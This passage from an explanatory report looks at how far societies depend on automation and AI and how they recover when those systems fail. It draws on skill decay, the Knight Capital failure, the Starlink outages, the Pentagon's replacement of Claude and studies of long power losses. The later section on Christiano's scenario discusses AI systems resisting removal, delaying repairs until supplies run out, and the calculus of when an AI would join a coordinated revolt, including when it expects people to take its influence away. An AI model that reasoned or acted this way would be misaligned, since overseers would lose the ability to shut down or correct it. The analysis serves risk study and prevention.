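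Later trials mostly show that AI can improve people's work while they learn less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89 per cent on a programming task, compared with 69 per cent for those without it. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41 per cent and the others 53 per cent. The gap was almost the same two days later, so the AI group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Of the 29 students in that group, 12 could not recall a single line of the code they had handed in.

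*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to simulating an outage, because participants lost the AI without warning. Half of them had AI for all but the last three of a series of fraction problems, and the rest had none. In the first experiment, the AI group got 57 per cent of the last three problems right, and the other group got 74 per cent. The researchers then found that how they excluded weak participants had probably exaggerated the gap. In a larger experiment without this flaw, the scores were 71 and 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints scored 76 per cent.

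Some evidence points the other way. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. Fan also describes an experiment with about 1,000 secondary school pupils, in which an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent but a version that gave hints instead of solutions did no detectable harm. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because the trials are small and short and the large datasets on AI use do not record what people can do without it.

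### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why even a modest loss of skill could matter a great deal in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

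Taking over from automation requires more skill than ordinary manual work, because something has already gone wrong, perhaps something nobody foresaw. But an operator who has spent years watching the automation has had little practice. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they learn to control a process well only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what state the plant is in. She noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone taking over in an emergency can't do.

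More reliable automation therefore makes the problem worse. An operator who has to take over from the automation once a week gets about 50 chances a year to practise. If the automation improves until this happens once in ten years, many operators will have no experience when they first have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the largest investment in training.

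She also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have. A test on today's staff could therefore give a misleadingly good result. The Polish and Norwegian studies share this limitation, since every endoscopist in them had learned to find growths unaided.

### Weeks, years, or longer

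The time it takes to restore a lost skill depends on how it was lost. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of an ability someone once had. In principle this is the easiest loss to repair, because the person only needs to practise again.

Such skills can fade within months. International aviation rules require air traffic controllers to requalify if they haven't used a rating for a set period, which can be six months at most. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined many earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than roughly 92 per cent of people had done at the end of training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

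Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern among airline pilots, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand, but they had more trouble tracking their position without the map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. A drill that tests only whether staff can work the controls could therefore miss the skills that have faded most. The operators who rebuilt the Iberian grid relied much more on such thinking skills than the Ukrainian crews who closed breakers by hand in 2015, which was a fairly simple physical task.

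When the staff have left, their replacements need full training. An American air traffic controller typically takes two to three years to qualify. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says that power plant operators and the dispatchers who direct electricity around the grid need several years of training and experience on site. The buffers in earlier sections lasted about two hours for flight data, two to eight hours for phone masts, and 33 days in the invented food example. Nobody could train a controller or a dispatcher from scratch in that time, so the fallback would depend on people who already knew the job.

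In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed about 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, most of the country's total. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept a reduced service running, and the government limited the number of flights. It expected to rebuild the workforce in about two years, but this took closer to ten. The country could wait because the remaining staff covered much of the demand and their equipment still worked.

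Training also needs teachers. Suppose a country needs 1,000 grid operators and has 100 left, and each can train two newcomers over two years while doing their own job. If the newcomers then teach too, there are 300 operators after two years and 900 after four. Starting with only 10, the country has 810 after eight years. Losing nine tenths of the teachers therefore adds about four years, but this kind of training is impossible if none are left.

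Knowledge that nobody on the staff ever learned is the hardest to restore. The gap at NATS was small, because staff at Swanwick could enter full flight plans even though those at Prestwick had never learned to. The American nuclear weapons programme had a larger gap in the 2000s, when it needed to make more of a classified warhead material known as Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, the programme had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Engineers had some records and samples from the people who once made it, and they worked out the process again, but the problem delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year. If an AI system had designed a process and always run it, there might be no former staff to consult.

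### Whether drills work

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors regularly work or do simulations with the AI switched off, and proposed separate records of how well they perform with and without it. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that factory operators could take manual control for a short time each shift.

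Practice preserves skill if it is frequent enough. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly gave excellent resuscitation, compared with 26, 21 and 15 per cent of the other groups. North American grid rules require only two hours of restoration training every two years for field crews who would do unusual switching after a blackout. That looks like too little, although switching and resuscitation are different skills.

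People may also learn to pass a familiar drill without learning to handle a surprise. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies that the pilots regularly practised, such as a stall. The pilots responded quickly when an emergency was presented as it was in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came as a surprise. So a utility that announces its exercise and runs the same fault every spring will probably overestimate its fallback capacity.

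Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss more growths. In the later months of the Polish study, doctors found growths in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. If that difference is real, a hospital that switched off the AI for one in 20 of its 10,000 colonoscopies would miss growths in about 15 more patients. Simulators avoid this risk, but as Bainbridge pointed out, their designers can include only the faults they have thought of. A hospital could also have a second doctor review the video with AI before the patient leaves.

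Recommendations alone may change little. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily tell how often pilots did so. An enforceable rule would have to set a minimum amount of practice and require someone to record it.

It would also have to cover staff numbers, because drills help only the people who take part. If running a waterworks by hand takes 20 operators and the company has kept two, those two could practise every week and still supply only about a tenth of the usual water.

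## Armed forces, and systems that keep acting

After an outage, people can go straight to repairs, but a system that keeps running and acts wrongly does more damage every minute, so they have to stop it before a fallback is of much use. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of such a system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how it happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

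### Four million trades from 212 orders

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function that counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using this function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting the old function.

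In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old function and reused the flag that had once switched the old one on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending new ones. The function turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

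Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, Knight's systems sent 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the old function. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

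Knight's engineers made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained the fault, so those servers began to run the old function too. Going back to the previous version is a sensible first response to a bad update, and it would have worked for CrowdStrike's customers.

According to the SEC, Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so the router stayed connected while engineers looked for the cause. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million, and probably less, since the failed repair came later and increased the flow of orders. Staff could have done this without understanding the fault, but they needed permission to stop trading that early.

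Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

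Nothing in the router worked against the engineers, and the damage stopped once they cut it off. A stockbroker can also cut off its system safely, but an army in battle may lose as much by switching a system off as by leaving it on.

### Two and a half hours without Starlink

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed around the world on 24 July 2025. Ukraine's forces use it for battlefield communications and some drone operations, and the country had received more than 50,000 terminals by that April. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote on Telegram at 10:41 pm that Starlink was down along the entire front, and later added that it was back by about 1:05 am (Arab News, *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*, 2025).

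The cause of the Starlink outage was conventional software. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink vice-president who blamed a failure of internal services that run the core of the network. Having spare terminals therefore did not help a unit.

Fighting continued with improvised fallbacks. Brovdi said that crews flew missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander told Reuters that his unit had postponed several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, said that without an internet connection, the ability to conduct combat operations was "practically gone". That may be true of units that coordinate through a cloud service like his, but it is too strong for the whole front, since Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during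 overnight global disruption* also reports that combat missions continued. Nobody has published how many missions Ukraine flew that night compared with a normal one, so it is unknown how much capacity the fallbacks preserved.

The outage may have done less harm because it affected both armies. Ukrainian officials said that Russian troops were also using Starlink widely, although the service does not operate in Russia. In the earlier model, d is the output people need to get by. An army's d depends on what its enemy can do, so it falls when the enemy loses the same tool at the same time.

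A later interruption mainly affected Russian forces. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that the great majority of Ukrainian users had registered theirs and had no serious trouble. Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, which some sources said limited their activity. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own terminals to the front. This was a quick start on replacing a communications network, but Russia's suppliers and transport were all working.

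The US Navy found a similar dependence in its trials of unmanned boats. A global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen of them drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Jeans in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Four months earlier, the network had performed poorly during trials that combined boats and flying drones, because controlling several vehicles took so much data. A Navy safety report quoted by Marine Link attributed the problem to reliance on Starlink "under multiple-vehicle load". Waymo's remote staff had much the same problem in San Francisco.

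### How much of the fighting drones do

These outages do not show how much strength an army would lose if its drones stopped working. In a February 2025 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment Ukraine was damaging and destroying.

Ukraine might not have kept 30 to 40 per cent of its striking power without drones. Artillery crews use drones to find their targets, so they would have hit less, but commanders would have moved guns and troops to cover some of the drones' work. The estimate is therefore a fair guide to how much Ukraine relied on drones, but not to how well it could have fought without them.

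Very few of those drones were autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 had AI guidance, or about half of one per cent. Those drones mostly used AI for only part of the flight, and a person chose the target. The share with AI guidance has probably grown a good deal since then. In 2024, losing contact with every drone might have changed the war within days, but a fault in the guidance software would hardly have affected it.

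Armies have a strong incentive to raise that share, because a drone that can complete its mission alone does not depend on a link that may fail. The Navy's boats drifted when they lost contact, which was harmless in a trial but would make them useless in a battle, so designers will want them to keep operating. But making armed machines more robust to an outage can also make them harder to stop, because they will carry on after their commander has changed the plan and cannot reach them.

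Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that President Trump had given Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, 90 days to submit a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, saw more continuity than change in the president's memo. How much control commanders keep would depend on the details of the new directive.

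### Seven months to replace one model

Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence and plan operations. In early 2026 the US government began an unplanned test of how quickly its military could switch to another model.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

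| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's order, and Hegseth's six-month deadline |
| 2 March | The State Department moves its chatbot to an OpenAI model |
| 27 August | First Pentagon deadline |
| 2 September | Deadline set in a memo of 6 March |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90 per cent of the classified work has moved |
| 29 September | Deadline set in a memo of 2 April |
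| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude |

The State Department switched in only three days. It moved its in-house chatbot to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, according to The Straits Times' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*. The replacement was worse in at least one way, because the chatbot's data now ended in May 2024, according to an internal document cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*.

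The Pentagon took much longer because staff and contractors had built other software around Claude. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month just to begin the phase-out (Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals*). Palantir, a software company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence and identifying targets. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild some of the software, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Developers also stood to lose the AI agents they had built to search large datasets.

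The same report says that in some cases staff went back to searching datasets manually with tools like Microsoft Excel. They could do this because they still had the data and knew how to use a spreadsheet. Nobody has published how much slower this was. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, called the change a loss of productivity and said that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

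In a memo described by CBS News, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A second, almost identical memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the 180 days from 2 April. Officials were to deal first with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Units could ask to keep Claude for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative" (CGTN, 2026), so the Pentagon evidently thought six months might be too short for some tasks.

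On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that Palantir had moved all of its Maven work off Anthropic's models months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). In the same report, Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, says that such tools "are not just plug and play".

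The change took 220 days, from Trump's order to the Pentagon's statement. This is a poor estimate of restoration time after a sudden failure, because Claude kept working while engineers prepared its replacements, so staff had little reason to hurry. Military Times quotes people who were delaying on purpose, some because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle. In an emergency, commanders could also have waived some of the certification, but they would then have been using a model that nobody had fully checked.

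In other respects the conditions were unusually good. OpenAI, Google and xAI all had models ready to sell, the engineers had working computers, and the Pentagon could move one system at a time. The Pentagon would have had none of these advantages after a failure that affected several AI companies at once. It would still have had people who had done the work before Claude, since the government had only been using Anthropic's models since 2024, but there will be fewer such people in ten years.

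The case also shows that a political decision can cause correlated failure without any fault or attack, since a single decision required many agencies and contractors to give up the same model. The supplier might equally have imposed the ban. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, giving weight to the fact that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. An army that gets its models from any outside company depends on that company in the same way.

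### When people must regain control first

Anthropic's models did nothing to stay in the Pentagon's systems, and Knight's router did nothing to stay connected. Christiano's scenario includes systems that would resist removal. People would then have to overcome the failed systems as well as replace them, and we can use the earlier model to estimate how much difference this makes.

Let C be the number of days until people regain control, and let a be the share of a normal day's output that the systems destroy or withhold each day until then. People draw d − m from their stock on an ordinary day of the failure, and d − m + a while the systems are still acting. If the repair can begin only once people are back in control, and then takes T days, they recover if

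C(d − m + a) + T(d − m) ≤ S.

In this example, the stock is again ten days of normal output, and people need 40 per cent of normal output. The systems withhold 20 per cent of a day's output each day, and people can do by hand exactly the work that was never automated. A repair takes two days at full capacity, or 20 days with an independent repair share of 10 per cent. The formula is used here without help from restored systems, because few engineers would trust machines that had just been working against them.

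| Days until people regain control | Highest automated share from which they recover |
|---|---|
| 0 (the systems simply stop) | 100% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 30 | 68% |
| Never | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but resistance by the systems lowers the threshold whichever numbers are used. A society that could recover from an outage at any level of automation may be unable to recover above 87 or 68 per cent if the systems resist. In the last row, people never get to make repairs, so they survive only if they can produce by hand what they need plus what the systems take.

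The model also shows that hostile systems could prevent recovery without winning a war, just by delaying the repair until the stock ran out. With full automation and the values above, a four-day delay is enough, because four days at 0.6 and 20 days at 0.4 use up more than the ten days of stock.

C depends on support work as well as weapons. Armed machines have their own buffer of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and a battery-powered drone can fly for perhaps half an hour. If people do the recharging, loading and repairs, an army of misbehaving drones would not last long once they stopped. It could last much longer if machines also ran the depots, the workshops and the power supply. The automated share of support work may therefore matter more than the automated share of weapons, but armies do not publish figures for support work.

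### The debate under Christiano's post

Several researchers argued about the military side of the scenario in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, thought the post misled readers by hardly mentioning robot armies. He wrote that "all armies worth anything" would be robotic by the time of such a failure, so AI systems in conflict with people would command a force that even a united humanity could not defeat.

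Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, but he expected the failure to come sooner. He argued that disaster should follow soon after it becomes possible, and that "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He worried that stressing these easier routes would make unity and stability look like a solution when they could only buy time. But he thought stressing robot armies could also mislead readers, since people would be in trouble with or without a literal robot army. Shulman accepted that AI might act earlier, since people are not united in practice, but he wanted it to be clear to readers that the story ends with AI controlling armed force.

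Christiano seems to be right about timing. In the example above, systems that could delay a repair by four days would do irreparable harm, which is a far lower bar than defeating every army on Earth. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, lowered the bar further in the same discussion, saying she could imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion, with most of the violence between people.

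Shulman's point bears on how long the loss would last. If people still controlled most of the world's armed force, they could probably retake a power station or a data centre eventually, and C would be finite. Otherwise, C might be infinite. Shulman also described a mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's automated army stays under human control. A surviving country like that might help others recover, as France helped Spain restart its grid, or it might only be able to defend itself.

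Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned why AI systems would cause such a failure. He wrote that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should watch each other and make disasters less likely. He compared them to world leaders. If every leader launched a coup at the same time, the world might already be unable to recover, but nobody expects this because the leaders would need a way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

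Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might be the faster or surer way for AI systems to gain influence. The systems might predict that people would otherwise take their influence back, that they could seize resources in the confusion, or that people desperate for help would give them more power. As a historical example of a joint failure without much coordination, he cited China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became independent rulers at around the same time. He thinks today's leaders do not launch coups together because most of them would gain nothing by it.

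### Motives and shared triggers

Ngo and Wei Dai were disagreeing about a gamble, which a little algebra makes easier to see. Suppose that a system gains G if it joins a revolt that succeeds and loses L if it joins one that fails. If it loses nothing by staying out, it should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above

L / (L + G).

A system that already has a lot of influence might lose 9 if a revolt fails and gain 1 if it succeeds, so it would need to be 90 per cent sure of success before joining. A system with little influence might lose 1 or gain 4, and would need to be only 20 per cent sure. This supports Ngo, because the systems a revolt most needs are the hardest to recruit.

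Wei Dai's first reason changes the calculation. If a system expects to lose K by staying out, because people are about to take its influence away, the required chance falls to

(L − K) / (L + G).

With K at 7, the influential system needs to be only 20 per cent sure. Ngo's objection is therefore strong until people start to remove the systems, at which point it becomes weak. This is a reason to reduce dependence on AI before it becomes dangerous rather than after.

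The chance of success depends partly on how many others join, which is why Ngo later called coordination the key issue. He thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies are now, and fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries. Wei Dai asked whether systems would not eventually cross such a threshold if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo answered that they probably would, but that this depended on many details, including how many powerful systems were on people's side and whether attack was easier than defence.

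However, systems can act at the same time without communicating. Suppose that each of 20 leaders independently has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a coup in a given year. The chance that all 20 attempt one that year is less than one in a trillion trillion. If the 20 are instead copies of one AI model, and the same kind of event would make any of them misbehave, the chance that they all misbehave is roughly the chance of that event, which might be 5 per cent. The two computers at NATS shut down together in this way.

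A shared trigger could also set off systems that do weigh their chances. They could all see a war or a large blackout at once, and each could infer that the others had seen it too. The inference is easier for copies of one model, because each has good reason to expect the others to reach the same decision. Ngo's comparison with world leaders is weakest for such copies, since no leader has that kind of evidence about the other leaders.

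Copies would not always act alike, because users give them different instructions and information. A copy that manages a fuel depot may never encounter the situation that triggers a failure in a copy in a drone. Models from different companies have less in common, although the research on correlated errors found that they still often make the same mistakes.

In another respect, automated armies are more worrying than the comparison with coups suggests. A president who attempts a coup needs thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with it, and some of them usually refuse. If machines do the soldiers' work, a fault or a bad decision at the top can take effect without the soldiers' cooperation.

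Wei Dai's own example, China's Warlord Era, suggests that a joint failure of military command can happen without a plot, but it is also a case of recovery, by people who still knew how to govern, farm and fight. Historians usually date the era from 1916 to 1928, so the commanders broke away over a period of years as the central government weakened, and much of the country was reunited, at least formally, within 12 years. The warlords fought each other, and their soldiers had to be fed and paid and could change sides.

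Ngo's objection applies only to systems with goals. Neither Knight's router nor the protective devices that disconnected power plants in Spain could weigh what they had to lose. So even if Ngo is entirely right, systems could still fail together by malfunction, and the dependence claim still holds. But a malfunctioning system does not adapt when people try to stop it, which keeps C short. Knight's engineers needed 45 minutes to stop the router, mostly because they had no rule requiring them to disconnect it.

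Failures that need no coordination are therefore usually easier to stop, and the hardest to stop require many systems with compatible aims. The exception is a single model with bad aims that an army uses nearly everywhere, because its copies would share both those aims and whatever triggers the failure. No public evidence suggests that any military system has such aims today, but until 2026 the Pentagon had only one model in its classified systems.

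In a later comment, Ngo wrote that he had lowered his confidence in Christiano's scenario because it was so vague. He asked whether AI would need to control armies for a failure to be irrecoverable, or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. The model partly resolves the first question. AI would not need to control armies, since a society with low stocks and almost no independent repair capacity could fail to recover from an ordinary outage. But AI control of armies would make recovery harder at every level of automation, because it lengthens C.

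The second question depends largely on how many models an army uses. Michael wanted several so that the Pentagon would always have access to the best one. Having several would also let commanders switch when one misbehaves, and Ngo's idea that AI systems would keep each other in check is more plausible when they are not copies. Both benefits depend on keeping the models separate. If one model ends up running the depots, communications and drones because it is the best that year, the others may be approved for use but control nothing when commanders need them.

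## Studies of a long loss of electricity and industry

Power returned to Spain and Portugal within a day, before most stores of food, fuel and medicine ran low. Researchers who study longer losses have mostly looked at causes other than AI, such as a solar storm, a cyberattack or a pandemic that keeps staff at home. Another cause they study is an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere, which can wreck electronics across much of a continent. No modern country has gone through a long loss of electricity and industry without outside help, so the results come from models and historical comparisons.

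### Harvests without pumps, fertiliser or fuel

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much harvests of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans would fall if the whole world lost electricity and, with it, most industry. These four crops provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across. For each crop, they fitted an equation that predicts a cell's present yield from its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil:

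ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures its effect. Because of the logarithm, each lost input removes a percentage of the remaining yield. For example, going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to the lightest cuts wheat yields by 45 per cent. Doing the same with pesticides cuts the remaining yield by 39 per cent, which leaves about a third of the original yield.

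The researchers then lowered the inputs to what farmers would still have. In the first year, powered irrigation stops and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but their tractors keep running. The world's above-ground diesel would last farms about 16 months if nobody else used it. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides, and work with cattle and manure.

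| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in North America and Oceania, by about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent later. In Europe and South America the loss grows from about 25 to 44 per cent, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75 per cent. The loss in Africa averages 26 per cent and changes little between the two periods, because many farmers there use few industrial inputs today. The model tends to overestimate yields where they are already low, so African losses could be larger.

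The estimated falls in yield are probably too small everywhere. The equation compares today's high-input farms with low-input ones, whose farmers have suitable seed and tools and know how to work without machines. A corn grower in Iowa who lost fertiliser and diesel would have none of these advantages. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and Moersdorf and colleagues doubt that there are enough traditional varieties to replace it. They also assume that some transport still works.

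### Feeding people by hand

David Denkenberger, an engineer who worked on the crop study, helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that plans for catastrophes like this. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, an earlier paper he wrote with Cole and other colleagues, assumed that yields would fall by 60 per cent, to roughly their pre-industrial level. It still concluded that farmers could grow 115 per cent of the food people need.

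This is possible because people now eat only part of what farmers grow. Much of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel, and about 35 per cent of food is wasted after harvest. Cole and colleagues assume that people stop feeding edible crops to animals and halve the waste. In their scenario, farmers also plant more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, and use ash from old timber as a source of potassium. The world has one head of cattle for every 1.2 hectares of cropland, while a typical draft animal before industrialisation worked 7.4 hectares. But few of today's cattle have pulled a plough, and people would also need to make the ploughs.

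The food would also be in the wrong places. Cole and colleagues estimate that without industry, North America would grow 5,500 kilocalories per person per day and Europe only 1,300. They propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, in wind-powered ships. They present this as technically possible and leave the economics and politics for later work. It isn't believable as a forecast, since governments struggle to agree to take in far fewer refugees even when their own people have enough to eat. But Cole and colleagues think other foods, such as fish and calories extracted from crop residues, could make moving people between continents unnecessary.

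In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate that preparing with radios, tested instructions and government plans would cost about $30 million, or $50 million on Sandberg's more cautious figures. About $5 million of this would buy ten long-range shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers that can print messages. Four fifths of the world's people would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, which is a day's travel without a motor. The messages would explain how to make water safe, build a wood stove or use a cow to pull a car. By comparison, protecting the American grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion.

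The $30 million pays for instructions, but not for the tools, seed or food that people would need to follow them. The spending could still save many lives, because people can't carry out a workable plan unless they can hear about it.

### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

A much bleaker estimate is that up to 90 per cent of Americans could die within a year of losing power. Its best-known source is a congressional hearing in July 2008. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In the novel, an EMP attack kills 90 per cent of Americans within a year. Bartlett asked William Graham, chairman of the commission Congress had set up to study EMP, whether this was realistic.

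Graham replied that it was "in the correct range", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He said nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not grow their own food. He thought about 30 million people, or ten per cent, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

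This reasoning treats a historical population as a limit on how many people the land can feed. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but 76 million in 1900, when farmers still relied mainly on horses. Another commissioner, Lowell Wood, compared a country without power to the America of the 1880s, which had 50 to 63 million people. In testimony quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, he gave the commission's estimate as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more". That range is too wide to give much support to any particular percentage.

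Peter Pry, who served on the commission's staff, denied that the figure came from a novel. In an Israel National News article, he wrote that estimates of two thirds to 90 per cent had been circulating since before 2001, and quoted Forstchen as saying that the novel drew on the commission's reports. Pry may be right that the estimates came before the novel, but he named no study that had calculated either figure. Officials then made the estimate better known by repeating it, but added no evidence for it. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, later repeated both numbers to Congress, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?* reported.

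*North Korea's Plenty Scary Without an Overhyped EMP Threat* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, as saying there was no "scientific basis" for such huge numbers. He mainly doubted how much damage an EMP would do, so his objection leaves open how many people would die if the power did stay off for a year. Researchers also disagree about how much damage solar storms would do. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that range from a large but manageable disruption to the loss of 10 to 15 per cent of the world economy.

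The food studies suggest that a 90 per cent death toll is too high an estimate if people can transport food. Cole and colleagues estimate that North American farms without industry could grow more than twice the food the population needs. For 90 per cent of people to die, transport, water supply and public order would have to fail almost everywhere for months. Graham agreed with Bartlett that an average city has about three days of food, so a very high death toll is conceivable. The 90 per cent figure does not come from a model of food, water and disease, so it is best read as a guess about social breakdown.

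The closest real case is Puerto Rico, where some people waited nearly a year for electricity after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Researchers at George Washington University estimated about 3,000 extra deaths in the first five months or so, roughly 0.1 per cent of the population. The mainland sent food, fuel and repair crews, so this toll is a poor guide to a global failure.

### Stocks against factories

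The table compares typical stocks with the time needed to make replacement equipment. The water, medicine and chip figures are rough norms, and the rest come from the hearing and the food studies.

| Stock or task | Time |
|---|---|
| Treated water in a town's tanks | About a day |
| Food in a city at normal use | 3 days |
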